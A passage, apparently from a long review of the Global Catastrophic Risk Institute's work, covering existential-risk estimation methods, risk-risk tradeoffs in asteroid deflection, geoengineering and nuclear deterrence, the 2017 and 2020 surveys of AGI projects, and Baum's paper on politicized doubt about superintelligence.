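|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models and past frequencies | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |
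| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

Structured discussion includes the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Beard and colleagues thought the field should use such methods much more, especially for AI, where every estimate they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They also showed how unreliable simple models can be, citing two estimates of the risk from laboratory influenza research that used the same model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. They praised Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear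 war as an example of good practice.

Baum replied in the same journal. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of his reply, points out that the methods rated as giving the best results are also rated the hardest to use. The table supports this, except for weighted surveys, which are rated harder than ordinary ones but no better. The ratings are informal judgements, though, and some such pattern is to be expected, since researchers have little reason to adopt a method that is both difficult and poor.

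Baum also questioned whether analysts always need to quantify a risk. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however large the risk is. In value-of-information terms, an estimate that cannot change a decision is not worth making. But nearly every measure uses money or attention that could go elsewhere, and integrated assessment exists to compare those uses. Baum's point applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, and is most useful as advice to check what a decision depends on before quantifying everything.

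In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that rigour and accessibility conflict but argued that the field could easily improve on both. Their first paper gives reasons to believe this. An hour of training in probability made forecasters noticeably more accurate, and researchers can explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty with almost no extra effort.

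The best methods are too expensive for some groups, but they are worth the cost for some decisions. A small institute cannot build a global climate model, but it could organize a panel of experts for far less than $400 million, the value of perfect information in Barrett's example. However, the institute would have to find the money for the study, while the benefit would go mainly to governments and large funders.

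### How much of the project GCRI completed

In 2017, two years after the launch, Baum and Barrett described their work as a concept and "some initial work". On its website, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also describes integrated assessment as a concept and an overarching framework, to which its studies of particular risks contribute.

Those studies cover much of the subject, and include the nuclear models, ASI-PATH, Barrett's method for valuing research, and the papers on asteroids and climate change. *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum 2022) argues that natural disasters may be a larger danger than earlier analyses found, because humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. None of this work adds up the risks or ranks measures against all of them. Barrett's example comes closest, but it has only three dangers and two measures, with inputs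 chosen for illustration. GCRI developed a method and several of the parts, but not the assessment itself. Its turn towards AI within months of the launch probably contributed to this.

Other organizations have finished broader surveys. Pamlin and Armstrong assessed a range of catastrophic risks for the Global Challenges Foundation, using published research, workshops and personal judgement. They gave probabilities, but Beard and colleagues criticized their report for lacking a transparent method for estimating them.

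RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) is the closest government equivalent. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It follows a 2022 law that required the US government to assess such risks, and it thanks officials at the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services for advice. GCRI's framework is more ambitious, since it would compare the cost-effectiveness of measures across all the risks. But RAND had officials who were already obliged to consider its results. Baum and Barrett's last step calls for such an audience, and GCRI had to find its own.

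## Measures that lower one risk and raise another

GCRI has analysed some individual measures that affect more than one catastrophic risk. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which a measure lowers one risk and raises another. Nuclear power, for example, can slow climate change but may also help countries acquire nuclear weapons. Whether such a measure makes the world safer depends on the balance of its effects:

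net change in risk = risk added − risk removed

GCRI's studies of asteroid deflection, geoengineering and nuclear deterrence all had to work with at least one term that was mostly guesswork.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid on course for Earth. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) asked whether a programme to prepare for such a deflection would reduce the risk of a collision by more than it increased the risk of nuclear war and other violent conflict.

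Nuclear explosives would have limited benefit, because other methods could deflect many asteroids. In 2022, for example, NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Baum concluded that nuclear explosives might be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but very severe. Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky similarly rejected the nuclear option for an object 10 to 50 metres across in *Nuclear Nonsolution* (2018). The legal scholar James Green writes in *Planetary Defense* that most scientific opinion now seems to favour nuclear explosives as the best or only option in extreme cases.

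The effect on war is harder to judge. Nuclear weapons may prevent major wars through deterrence, but they also make the wars that occur more destructive. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum wrote that it was unclear which effect was stronger, and the paper reached no firm conclusion. He thought, with low confidence, that a nuclear programme would tend to increase total risk. Four years earlier, he had written in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* that a stockpile reserved for asteroids deserved serious consideration and, at first glance, should not interfere with disarmament.

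The two sides of the tradeoff differ enormously in scale. Suppose an asteroid that only a nuclear explosive could stop arrives once in a million years, and the explosive would work 80% of the time. The programme would then prevent 0.8 collisions per million years. If nuclear war has a probability of 1% a year and would be equally bad, the programme does net harm if it raises that probability to 1.0001%. If the collision would be a hundred times worse than the war, an increase to 1.01% would still be enough. Equally small decreases would make the programme look excellent, and no existing model of nuclear war is precise enough to estimate such small changes.

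This calculation applies to a programme that governments set up before they know of any threat. If astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course, the probability of impact could be close to one, and the case for using a nuclear explosive would be much stronger. But governments can't wait for such a discovery, because the collisions that might require nuclear explosives are also the ones that leave the least time to prepare.

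Some evidence suggests that asteroid defence can slow disarmament. Tate (2014), in *Nukes for defence against asteroids?*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had put off dismantling some warhead components because they might be useful against asteroids. Scientific American had earlier described NASA's study of ways to divert asteroids, which Congress ordered in 2005, as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons.

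Baum examined this concern in a companion paper, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (2021). He found that asteroid defence would conflict with disarmament only in future decades, if countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than they do now. Keeping ten explosives for use against asteroids would matter a great deal if every other country had given up its nuclear weapons, but hardly at all while thousands of warheads exist. He also considers whether a nuclear deflection programme would break treaties or weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons, and offers a framework for weighing these drawbacks against the risks from asteroids and nuclear attack.

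The legal problem also makes the benefit harder to estimate. Palmer (2025) notes that a nuclear version of the DART test would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere. So researchers may never test the method on a real asteroid. Two international groups already coordinate asteroid warnings and plan missions, but *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) points out that some countries are not members and that the groups cannot enforce their recommendations. It calls for a stronger agreement, partly to make conflict over asteroid defence less likely. If countries agreed in advance who could launch a nuclear explosive and when, a programme would probably add less to the risk of war.

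### Asteroids mistaken for attacks

The 2021 paper also covers asteroid impacts that a country might mistake for an attack. GCRI's earlier collection of nuclear incidents included 15 false alarms, none of which involved a real explosion. An asteroid impact would cause a real explosion, which might make it a more convincing false alarm.

Baum found seven past events that could have started a conflict this way. They range from an explosion over the Pacific in 1990 to one over the Bering Sea in 2018 that released 173 kilotons of energy, more than ten times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The US military assessed both as possible nuclear events. Nobody retaliated in any of the seven cases. They show that the confusion is possible, but they cannot show how likely retaliation is, for the same reason that other near misses cannot.

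Astronomers can reduce this danger by warning governments and armed forces about incoming objects. Better detection also leaves more time to deflect an asteroid, so it lowers both risks.

### When geoengineering stops

The side effect is larger in Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), *Double Catastrophe*. The paper concerns a form of geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, in which people cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. At the time, researchers estimated that this might cost as little as several billion dollars a year and take about ten years to set up. It could cool the Earth quickly enough to prevent, for example, the imminent collapse of an ice sheet. The danger arises if it stops suddenly:

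1. The particles hold temperatures steady while greenhouse gases continue to accumulate.
2. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster destroys society's ability to replace the particles.
3. The remaining particles drift towards the poles and fall out of the stratosphere within about five years.
4. Temperatures rise by around 2°C a decade, about ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared, until they approach the level they would have reached without geoengineering.
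5. The survivors of the original disaster have to cope with this warming as well.

Baum and colleagues considered food the most obvious problem. Survivors who had lost trade, fuel and fertilizer might still farm by hand in a stable climate. If the climate changed every few years, they might not know which crops to plant or have the right seeds. The researchers could not rule out human extinction, but also thought survivors might adapt and rebuild.

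The severity of the outcome depends partly on who runs the programme. If one country ran it, a local disaster or a change of government could end it, but other countries could take over and phase it out gradually. A broad coalition would be much harder to disrupt. In the authors' view, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza pandemic would have been destructive enough to stop one, since major industrial countries survived both. A coalition therefore makes a sudden stop less likely but more dangerous, because any disaster that stopped a global coalition would leave few people able to restart the programme.

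Nuclear war complicates the sequence because smoke from burning cities would cool the planet while the stratospheric particles were disappearing. Temperatures might drop quickly, then rise quickly once the smoke and particles had cleared. Baum and colleagues left the details to climate modellers.

They assumed that the aim should be to minimize the chance of permanently destroying advanced civilization. They also assumed that geoengineering would almost eliminate this danger as long as it continued, that it would rarely stop without a separate disaster, and that it would not change how often such disasters happen. Under these assumptions, their equation says to use geoengineering if

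P(R) × P(L | R) > P(D) × [P(L | D, warming) − P(L | D)]

R is ordinary climate change with no separate disaster, D is a disaster large enough to stop geoengineering, and L is the permanent loss of advanced civilization. The left side is the danger that geoengineering removes, and the right side is the danger it adds, because stopping it would add rapid warming to a disaster that people might otherwise have survived.

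Suppose that such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and that it would permanently end civilization 10% of the time on its own but 20% of the time with rapid warming. Rapid warming then adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, to the chance that civilization ends. Geoengineering is worthwhile only if ordinary climate change has more than about a 1.1% chance of ending civilization. If rapid warming raised the disaster's chance of ending civilization from 10% to only 11%, the required chance would fall to about 0.11%. The decision therefore depends on how much harder recovery would be in a rapidly warming world, which Baum and colleagues said almost nobody understood.

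The difference in brackets could be negative, because a society that had used geoengineering to avoid decades of climate damage might be stronger when disaster struck. Baum and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought rapid warming would probably outweigh the added strength. Geoengineering could also make the disaster itself more likely, by provoking a war over the climate, or less likely, by making countries more resilient.

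They suggested that it might be right to avoid researching the technology, so that future leaders would not be tempted to use it. Their analysis does not support going that far. They also suggested spreading the ability to run the programme across many regions, so that others could continue if one collapsed, which would require research and preparation. A government could still start a cheap programme in an emergency without having done either. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, warn that the unforeseen consequences could be dramatic if nobody investigates the possible harms first.

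*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) reports a debate over how serious the effects of suddenly stopping geoengineering would be and how well people could manage them, with global societal collapse at one extreme. The case for cutting emissions depends less on the answer, because lower emissions reduce climate damage if geoengineering is never used and reduce the sudden warming if it is used and then stops. Baum and colleagues' main reservation was that costly cuts might weaken economies and leave them less able to withstand other disasters.

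### Smaller arsenals and other ways to deter

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) looked for a measure that nuclear-armed states might accept and that would avoid catastrophic nuclear winter. He argued that these states are unlikely to give up deterrence, so they need a form of it that could not cause a global catastrophe.

Baum started with a much-studied scenario in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over each other's cities. In the simulations he cited, the planet cools by about 1.25°C within a year. Harvests in China and the American Midwest fall by 10 to 30%, and one analysis put at least two billion people at risk of starvation. He compared this with the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which cooled the planet by about 0.5°C and caused major food shortages.

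Baum proposed a limit of about 50 nuclear weapons for the whole world, which then had about 16,000. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea would have had to make radical cuts. The limit is a cautious judgement, since nobody knows how much cooling would cause a global catastrophe. Baum thought the climate science was basically sound and that further research might justify a higher limit. Later simulations, described earlier, found no nuclear winter after a regional war, which strengthens the case for a higher limit.

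Smaller nuclear arsenals could make nuclear wars less damaging but more frequent. Suppose they cut the chance that a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe from 50% to 5%. They would then reduce the total risk of catastrophe unless they made nuclear war at least ten times as likely. Deterrence could therefore weaken considerably without raising the total risk, but this comparison leaves out any new danger from the weapons that replace the nuclear ones.

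Baum considered conventional forces, long-range conventional strikes, cyber weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and several specialized nuclear weapons. He rejected contagious biological weapons because they could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear winter. He thought non-contagious biological weapons and some specialized nuclear weapons were the most promising. He called these results tentative because he had paid little attention to whether the options were politically acceptable.

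### The reaction to winter-safe deterrence

Most of the response focused on the suggestion about biological weapons. Baum summarized his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2015, and the magazine then hosted a debate among specialists. Gregory Koblentz, a biological weapons researcher at George Mason University, wrote there that Baum had uncritically accepted the old myth of a "poor man's atomic bomb". He considered it simplistic to treat biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear weapons just because they might kill as many people. He also found the legal and moral implications of a biological arms race disturbing. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, argued that the international ban on biological weapons makes the United States safer.

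Baum replied in *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons* that the idea might prove infeasible but deserved closer study because large nuclear arsenals put civilization at risk. He later changed his mind about the main point in dispute, writing on his *Debate Page* that the discussion had produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all". He thanked his critics but regretted the harsh tone of some early responses online, which he feared would discourage researchers from proposing controversial ideas.

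Contemporary Security Policy, which had published the article, also held a symposium on it, with contributions from the security scholars Christian Enemark, Jean Pascal Zanders and Patricia Lewis. In his reply, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk*, Baum said the debate had helped refine parts of the concept and given an early sense of how people might receive it. The article was a finalist for the journal's 2016 prize for the best article of the previous year.

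Baum's change of mind weakens his claim that winter-safe deterrence appeared feasible, because he had lost one of his most promising substitutes for nuclear weapons. States that consider large arsenals essential would have less reason to accept the limit. The argument for smaller arsenals is unaffected, since the danger of nuclear winter does not depend on what replaces the weapons.

The objections also involve a risk that a simple comparison of nuclear arsenals leaves out. The Biological Weapons Convention bans both contagious and non-contagious weapons, so a country that abandoned it for a safer deterrent could make an engineered pandemic more likely. James Revill and Caitríona McLeish argued in the Guardian that the treaty, then marking its fortieth anniversary, should survive the debate. Baum agreed, and said he hoped treaties were not so fragile that publishing a new idea could destroy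 them.

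## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

Barrett and Baum's fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe included review boards that could stop dangerous AI projects. Such a board would need to know which projects exist. Earlier technical surveys described how selected AGI systems worked, but none was meant to list every project and describe who ran it. Baum attempted this in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated the list and filled many of its gaps.

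For the 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects, the researchers read websites, papers and news articles and sorted what they found into categories. They didn't send out a questionnaire. In the 2009 survey that Baum helped to run, by contrast, AGI specialists answered questions about the future.

When he announced the 2017 survey in GCRI's newsletter, Baum wrote that research on AGI risk had been "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs" in AGI development. Some of that research raised questions that a list of projects could help to answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model of a race to build AGI. In the model, the danger rises when there are more teams, when each team cares more about its own AGI coming first, and when their abilities are similar, because skimping on safety then gives a bigger advantage. Applying the model requires knowing how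 many projects there are, what their goals are and how capable they are.

### Finding the projects

According to GCRI, Baum's sources in 2017 included 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the field's main conference and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. In 2020 the researchers went through the newer journal issues and proceedings, and added suggestions from readers and searches of Crunchbase, which lists companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They collected most of the data between June and September and searched mainly in English.

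A project qualified if it described itself as an AGI project or was trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The researchers counted it as active in 2020 if they found any update from 2018 to 2020. A blog post or a change to a website was enough, since the technical work might be private. The 2020 list of 72 projects therefore includes some that had already closed, such as Uber's AI laboratory, which the company shut down during the COVID-19 pandemic.

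A separate appendix lists another 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. Some may have used the term to attract attention. The researchers left out groups that worked only on safety or hardware.

The most important exclusion was deep learning projects that did not say they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning is the technique behind today's language models. There were too many of these projects to examine one by one, and they would have dominated the results. The list included DeepMind, which Google owned, but not Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research groups, because Google Brain focused on narrow AI, meaning AI for particular tasks.

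### Seven attributes and two examples

The researchers recorded seven attributes for each project. The table gives the rules for each attribute and the results for OpenAI, one of the largest projects, and Drayker, one of the smallest.

| Attribute | Rule | OpenAI | Drayker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private company, public company or none; some projects have two | Nonprofit and private company | None |
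| Open-source code | "Yes" for any AGI code online, "restricted" for code available on request, otherwise "no" | Yes | Restricted |
| Military connections | "Yes" for any identifiable link, "no" for a project that rules them out, otherwise "unspecified" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Country | The country of the project's leadership, plus any partner countries | United States | Brazil |
| Stated goals | To benefit humanity, knowledge, animals, ecosystems, advanced beings or the builders' profits; or "unspecified" | Humanitarian | Humanitarian |
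| Engagement with safety | "Active" for dedicated work, "moderate" for acknowledging the issue, "dismissive" for rejecting it, otherwise "unspecified" | Active | Unspecified |
| Size | Five bands, from about 5 full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more, adjusted for funding, publications and other signs | Large | Small |

The 2017 survey listed OpenAI as a nonprofit. The 2020 survey listed it as both a nonprofit and a private company because it had set up a capped-profit company in 2019 to raise more money. The researchers classed its goals as humanitarian because it wanted the benefits of AGI spread widely and evenly. They classed it as active on safety because safe AGI was part of its mission and it worked with DeepMind on long-term safety. They also gave it a "yes" for open-source code, though a project could get this by publishing only some of its code and keeping its most capable system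 private.

Drayker called itself a "federation" and an "embassy", and seemed to have one public member, Hyadhuad Lucer. It planned to finish its first main projects between 2027 and 2030. Its GitHub pages contained no code, but people with a Drayker account might have had access to more, so the researchers marked its code as restricted. They labelled Drayker humanitarian because its website promised to unlock humanity's potential.

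OpenAI and Drayker each count as one humanitarian project. A project gets this label for any explicit statement about helping humanity, however vague. Graphen, an American company selling AI products to businesses, received it for wanting to "make an impact in real life". Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the results on goals were the most open to interpretation. They published the evidence for each judgement in an appendix of more than 70 pages, so readers can check the labels.

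### Forty-five projects, or seventy

Baum found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Most of this 60% increase came from better searching, so the field itself grew by less.

To separate growth from better searching, the researchers used their 2020 findings to recount the projects active in 2017. They counted 70: Baum's original 45, another 24 that were still active in 2020, and BasicAI, which had since stopped. Of the 70, 57 stayed active and 13 did not. Another 15 became active after 2017, bringing the 2020 total to 72.

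Baum had therefore found 64% of the projects now known to have been active in 2017. Six of the 25 he missed had no public presence at the time. Excluding those six, he had found 70%.

Most of the projects he missed were small. He found only 13 of the 28 projects in the smallest band and 12 of the 21 in the next, but 14 of the 15 medium-sized projects and all six of the larger ones. The 2017 list was therefore a good guide only to the larger projects, at least among those that met the survey's definition.

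The gaps also distorted the picture of the field. The first two columns of the table below both describe 2017 and differ because of the projects Baum missed. The difference between the second and third shows change over time.

| | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, recounted in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
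| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With open-source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| With humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| With goals of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

With the recount, the number of private company projects rose from 32 to 39, though without it the number would seem to have more than tripled, from 11. The choice of search tools explains much of the difference. Crunchbase, a database of companies, supplied 14 of the 29 private company projects that were new to the 2020 list.

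The recount is also biased, because in 2020 the researchers could find projects that had been hidden in 2017 and had since become public, but not those still hidden in 2020. Based on the six from 2017, they suggested that about six more might exist. Adding these would bring the 2020 total to 78, an increase of 11% since 2017 instead of 3%. Both searches may have missed other projects, so 72 is a minimum.

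### Who was building AGI

More than half of the 72 projects were at least partly in private companies, and 15 were at least partly in academic institutions. Only three had a home in government. GCRI describes three main clusters:

- companies that say they want to benefit humanity and are active on safety
- academic projects that want to advance knowledge and are not active on safety
- small private companies with various goals that are not active on safety

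The four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Blue Brain, based in Switzerland, was simulating the mouse brain, and the Human Brain Project was a European neuroscience and brain simulation programme. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, some of which were one-person hobbies.

The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four. The total of 37 countries includes partners, and only 23 led a project. Six of the 37 appear only because they took part in the Human Brain Project. Of the nine projects with a Chinese leader or partner, six also involved the United States, which Fitzgerald and colleagues took as a sign of cooperation more than competition. They acknowledged that searching in English could miss projects in other languages, which makes the small number of Chinese projects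 one of the less certain results.

Nine projects had identifiable military connections, seven led from the United States and two from China. Most of the American projects had received military money for basic research. Cyc, a company project that tries to give computers common sense, had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism. Researchers from the two Chinese projects had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The survey found no sign that any armed force was pursuing AGI to gain a major strategic advantage.

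That finding is limited because only two projects ruled out military connections, and the position of another 61 was unknown. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that many of the 61 probably had none, and they pointed out that a government seeking military dominance through AGI would probably keep its project secret. The surveys could detect only public projects, so they cannot rule out a secret one.

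Profit is also probably a more common goal than it appears. Forty-five projects were at for-profit companies, but only three gave profit as a goal. The researchers counted only explicit statements, and companies have good reason to talk about curing diseases rather than making money for shareholders.

### How many worked on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues classed 18 projects as active on safety, 12 as moderate and four as dismissive. They found too little information to class the other 38, some of which may have worked on safety privately. The finding that most projects were not active is still well supported by the public record, which shows dedicated effort at only a quarter of them.

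The "active" category covers very different levels of effort. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, is included because its website called its AI trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro, another small company, is included because it promised to build in unprecedented safety, although its leader had called a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios "logically incoherent". OpenAI and DeepMind, which collaborated on long-term safety research, are in the same category. The figure of 18 is therefore closer to a count of projects that said something encouraging about safety than of serious safety programmes.

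The researchers singled out academic projects for having done relatively little about safety, but their data only weakly support this. Among purely academic projects, 5 of 13 (38%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of 42 purely corporate projects (45%). Counting only active projects reverses the order, with 4 of 13 academic projects (31%) and 9 of 42 corporate ones (21%). The numbers are too small for either comparison to mean much. A project's goals made slightly more difference. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals were active or moderate, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only goal was to advance knowledge.

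### The policy conclusions

Both surveys include policy advice based on these patterns. The United States and its allies hosted most of the projects, including all the largest, so Baum thought a relatively small group of friendly governments could set rules for much of the field. Since few projects belonged to governments, Fitzgerald and colleagues expected governments mainly to regulate private companies.

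Companies and universities would need different rules. For universities, the researchers suggested review boards to evaluate risky research, as Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed in 2013. This was less important by 2020 because there were fewer academic projects. For companies, they wanted more attention to corporate governance and to how money shapes decisions. Baum was particularly concerned that if long-term AGI research began to earn money in the short term, companies would do more of it and resist restrictions harder. In 2020 the researchers saw only hints of this.

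Open-source code complicated regulation because people anywhere could use it. Experts disagreed about whether open development was good. Goertzel preferred it because he feared that large companies would concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their favour. Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same code, the race to build AGI would be closer and more dangerous. The 2020 survey found that 33 projects published some of their code, but data on how common the practice was could not settle the disagreement.

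The researchers were fairly hopeful about avoiding a race. Many projects shared staff, parent organizations or research, and most of those that stated goals wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. Projects that agree on their goals have less reason to compete. But the evidence of agreement comes largely from mission statements, and two companies can both want to help humanity while each believes it should be the one to build AGI. The projects found for the first time in 2020 also had fewer connections with the rest of the field.

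### "Little change" in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field had seen "little change" since 2017, which was correct by the attributes they measured. But in May 2020, shortly before they began collecting data, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. The survey's entry for OpenAI does not mention GPT-3, and a more capable system would not have changed any of OpenAI's seven labels.

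The entry mentions that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to develop AGI, with plans to scale up Microsoft's cloud computing. This turned out to be one of the most important facts in the document, because computing power has been central to the progress of language models since then. But it affected the results very little. OpenAI's new company changed its institution type, one of 22 labels that changed because of developments in the projects themselves. OpenAI was already in the largest size band, so more money and computers could not move it higher.

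The researchers acknowledged this gap. They wrote that a project's ability to build AGI probably mattered more than its size, and that this ability depended partly on computing power, which projects often did not report. They used size as a rough substitute for this ability. But they also wrote that regulation would be difficult because people could develop AGI anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". The most capable language models have instead required enormous computing power to train.

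The surveys' advice did not distinguish between published code and published trained models. Published code is less of a problem for regulators if few people can afford to train a powerful model with it. A published trained model is a bigger problem, because others can use and modify it without paying for the training. The suggestion that policymakers might concentrate on the largest projects has held up better, since the need for computing power favours organizations with a lot of money.

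Size only partly predicted which projects would matter. OpenAI and DeepMind became leaders in the field, but the two large brain-simulation projects did not. A reader in 2020 could not have used the seven attributes to tell which pair would succeed, because the researchers deliberately did not judge whether a project's technical approach would work.

Baum's concern about profit was well founded. Aguirre's 2025 figure of hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI investment shows that companies no longer have to wait for AGI before they can raise money from the work. This investment gives them strong commercial reasons to continue and to oppose rules that would slow them down, whether or not the work is profitable.

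### Developers that were not on the list

Of the sixteen companies and institutes that signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, only four had a project among the 72 in the 2020 survey: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, then called Facebook. Four others, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, did not exist in 2020. The researchers searched Amazon, another signatory, and found no AGI project there. They also looked at IBM but excluded its work on brain-like computing as hardware research.

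The comparison is not entirely fair, because the summit covered developers of advanced AI in general, while the surveys covered AGI projects. But it shows how quickly such a list goes out of date and how much its contents depend on the definition used. A company could become important to AGI policy without calling its work AGI. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which the survey had excluded. Fitzgerald and colleagues had warned that if deep learning could lead to AGI, the field "would look substantially different" from their description.

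Anthropic's history also weakens the survey's argument that shared staff make a race less likely. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Both companies say they want AI to benefit humanity, and both would probably count as active on safety under the survey's rules. People who move between projects can spread good safety practices, but they can also start rival projects.

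It is unclear whether anyone has made a comparable list for 2025 or 2026. More recent work tends to examine a few leading developers closely. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026), for example, has separate sections on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Indexes of AI developers are also selective. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades leading companies on their safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models.

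These indexes measure what a company does in much more detail than a label such as "active", and they are more useful for regulating today's largest companies than a new count of projects would be. But they only cover companies that are already prominent. A broad search can find a developer earlier, although most of the projects it finds will be more like Drayker than OpenAI. A new survey would be most useful if it kept the broad search and also recorded each project's computing power, which would help show which small projects could grow into large ones.

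## Doubt about AI risk as a political tool

Baum feared that companies would resist restrictions on AGI more strongly if developing it became profitable. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) considers how companies could resist by encouraging doubt about whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous, much as the tobacco industry encouraged doubt that smoking causes cancer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2018) presented the paper as an example of using lessons from one risk to study another.

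### From tobacco to superintelligence

Baum's first premise is that industries have promoted doubt to delay regulation. In 1954, when there was already substantial evidence that smoking caused cancer, American tobacco companies set up a research committee to create the impression of a debate about the link. Journalists who wanted to be balanced often presented the two sides as equals. The industry went on funding favorable research for decades, until a federal court ruled in 2006 that it had conspired to deceive the public. Baum describes similar campaigns by fossil fuel and chemical companies. ExxonMobil, for example, expressed far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents or its scientists' published papers.

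The second premise is that AI developers could have the same motive. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent all had AGI projects in 2018, and enough money to run a campaign as large as any by the tobacco industry. But companies generally promote doubt only when regulation threatens their profits, and it was unclear how profitable AGI would be. Baum also cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, which found that they mostly held liberal views but opposed government regulation.

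His third premise is that uncertainty makes doubt about superintelligence easy to promote. Climate projections rest partly on simple physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory. There is no equally simple theory of intelligence, and building a superintelligence to test its safety might cause the catastrophe. Baum added that many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence for their own reasons, so a company would only have to publicize their views. Many of the best-informed experts also build AI for a living, which he compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get information.

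Baum concluded that companies could run such a campaign and that it would probably work. His premises show that companies have the motive and ability, but not how likely they are to do it. He thought they might instead try to avoid regulation by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible. He also acknowledged that a campaign might do no harm, because the sceptics could be right or the regulations could be bad.

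### What Baum saw in 2018

In 2018, Baum found no campaign to spread doubt about AI risk like those on tobacco or climate change, and he judged that most of the scepticism was honest. Sceptics were not buying advertisements and mostly did not attack their opponents. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologized. Only two of the 45 projects in Baum's 2017 survey dismissed concern about AGI risk.

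He did see "hints" of political motives in three groups. Some AI academics wanted to protect their field, which had lost funding in earlier decades after grand predictions failed. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed superintelligence in a way that suited his broader account of human progress, though Baum knew of no evidence about his motives. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also expressed scepticism. One journalist suggested that Zuckerberg did not want people to think of computers as inherently risky, but Baum acknowledged that this might be "just conjecture".

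In each case an observer had inferred the motive from what the person stood to gain. Baum foresaw a corporate campaign to promote doubt about superintelligence but did not claim to have found one.

### A sincere sceptic with an interested funder

Baum defines "politicized skepticism" as publicly expressed doubt meant to achieve something other than better understanding. The kind that concerned him most is manufactured doubt, in which people promote uncertainty to delay regulation or protect an interest. The term also covers other cases, such as religious activists disputing evolution. Baum admits that a single remark can serve both a political purpose and an honest attempt to understand.

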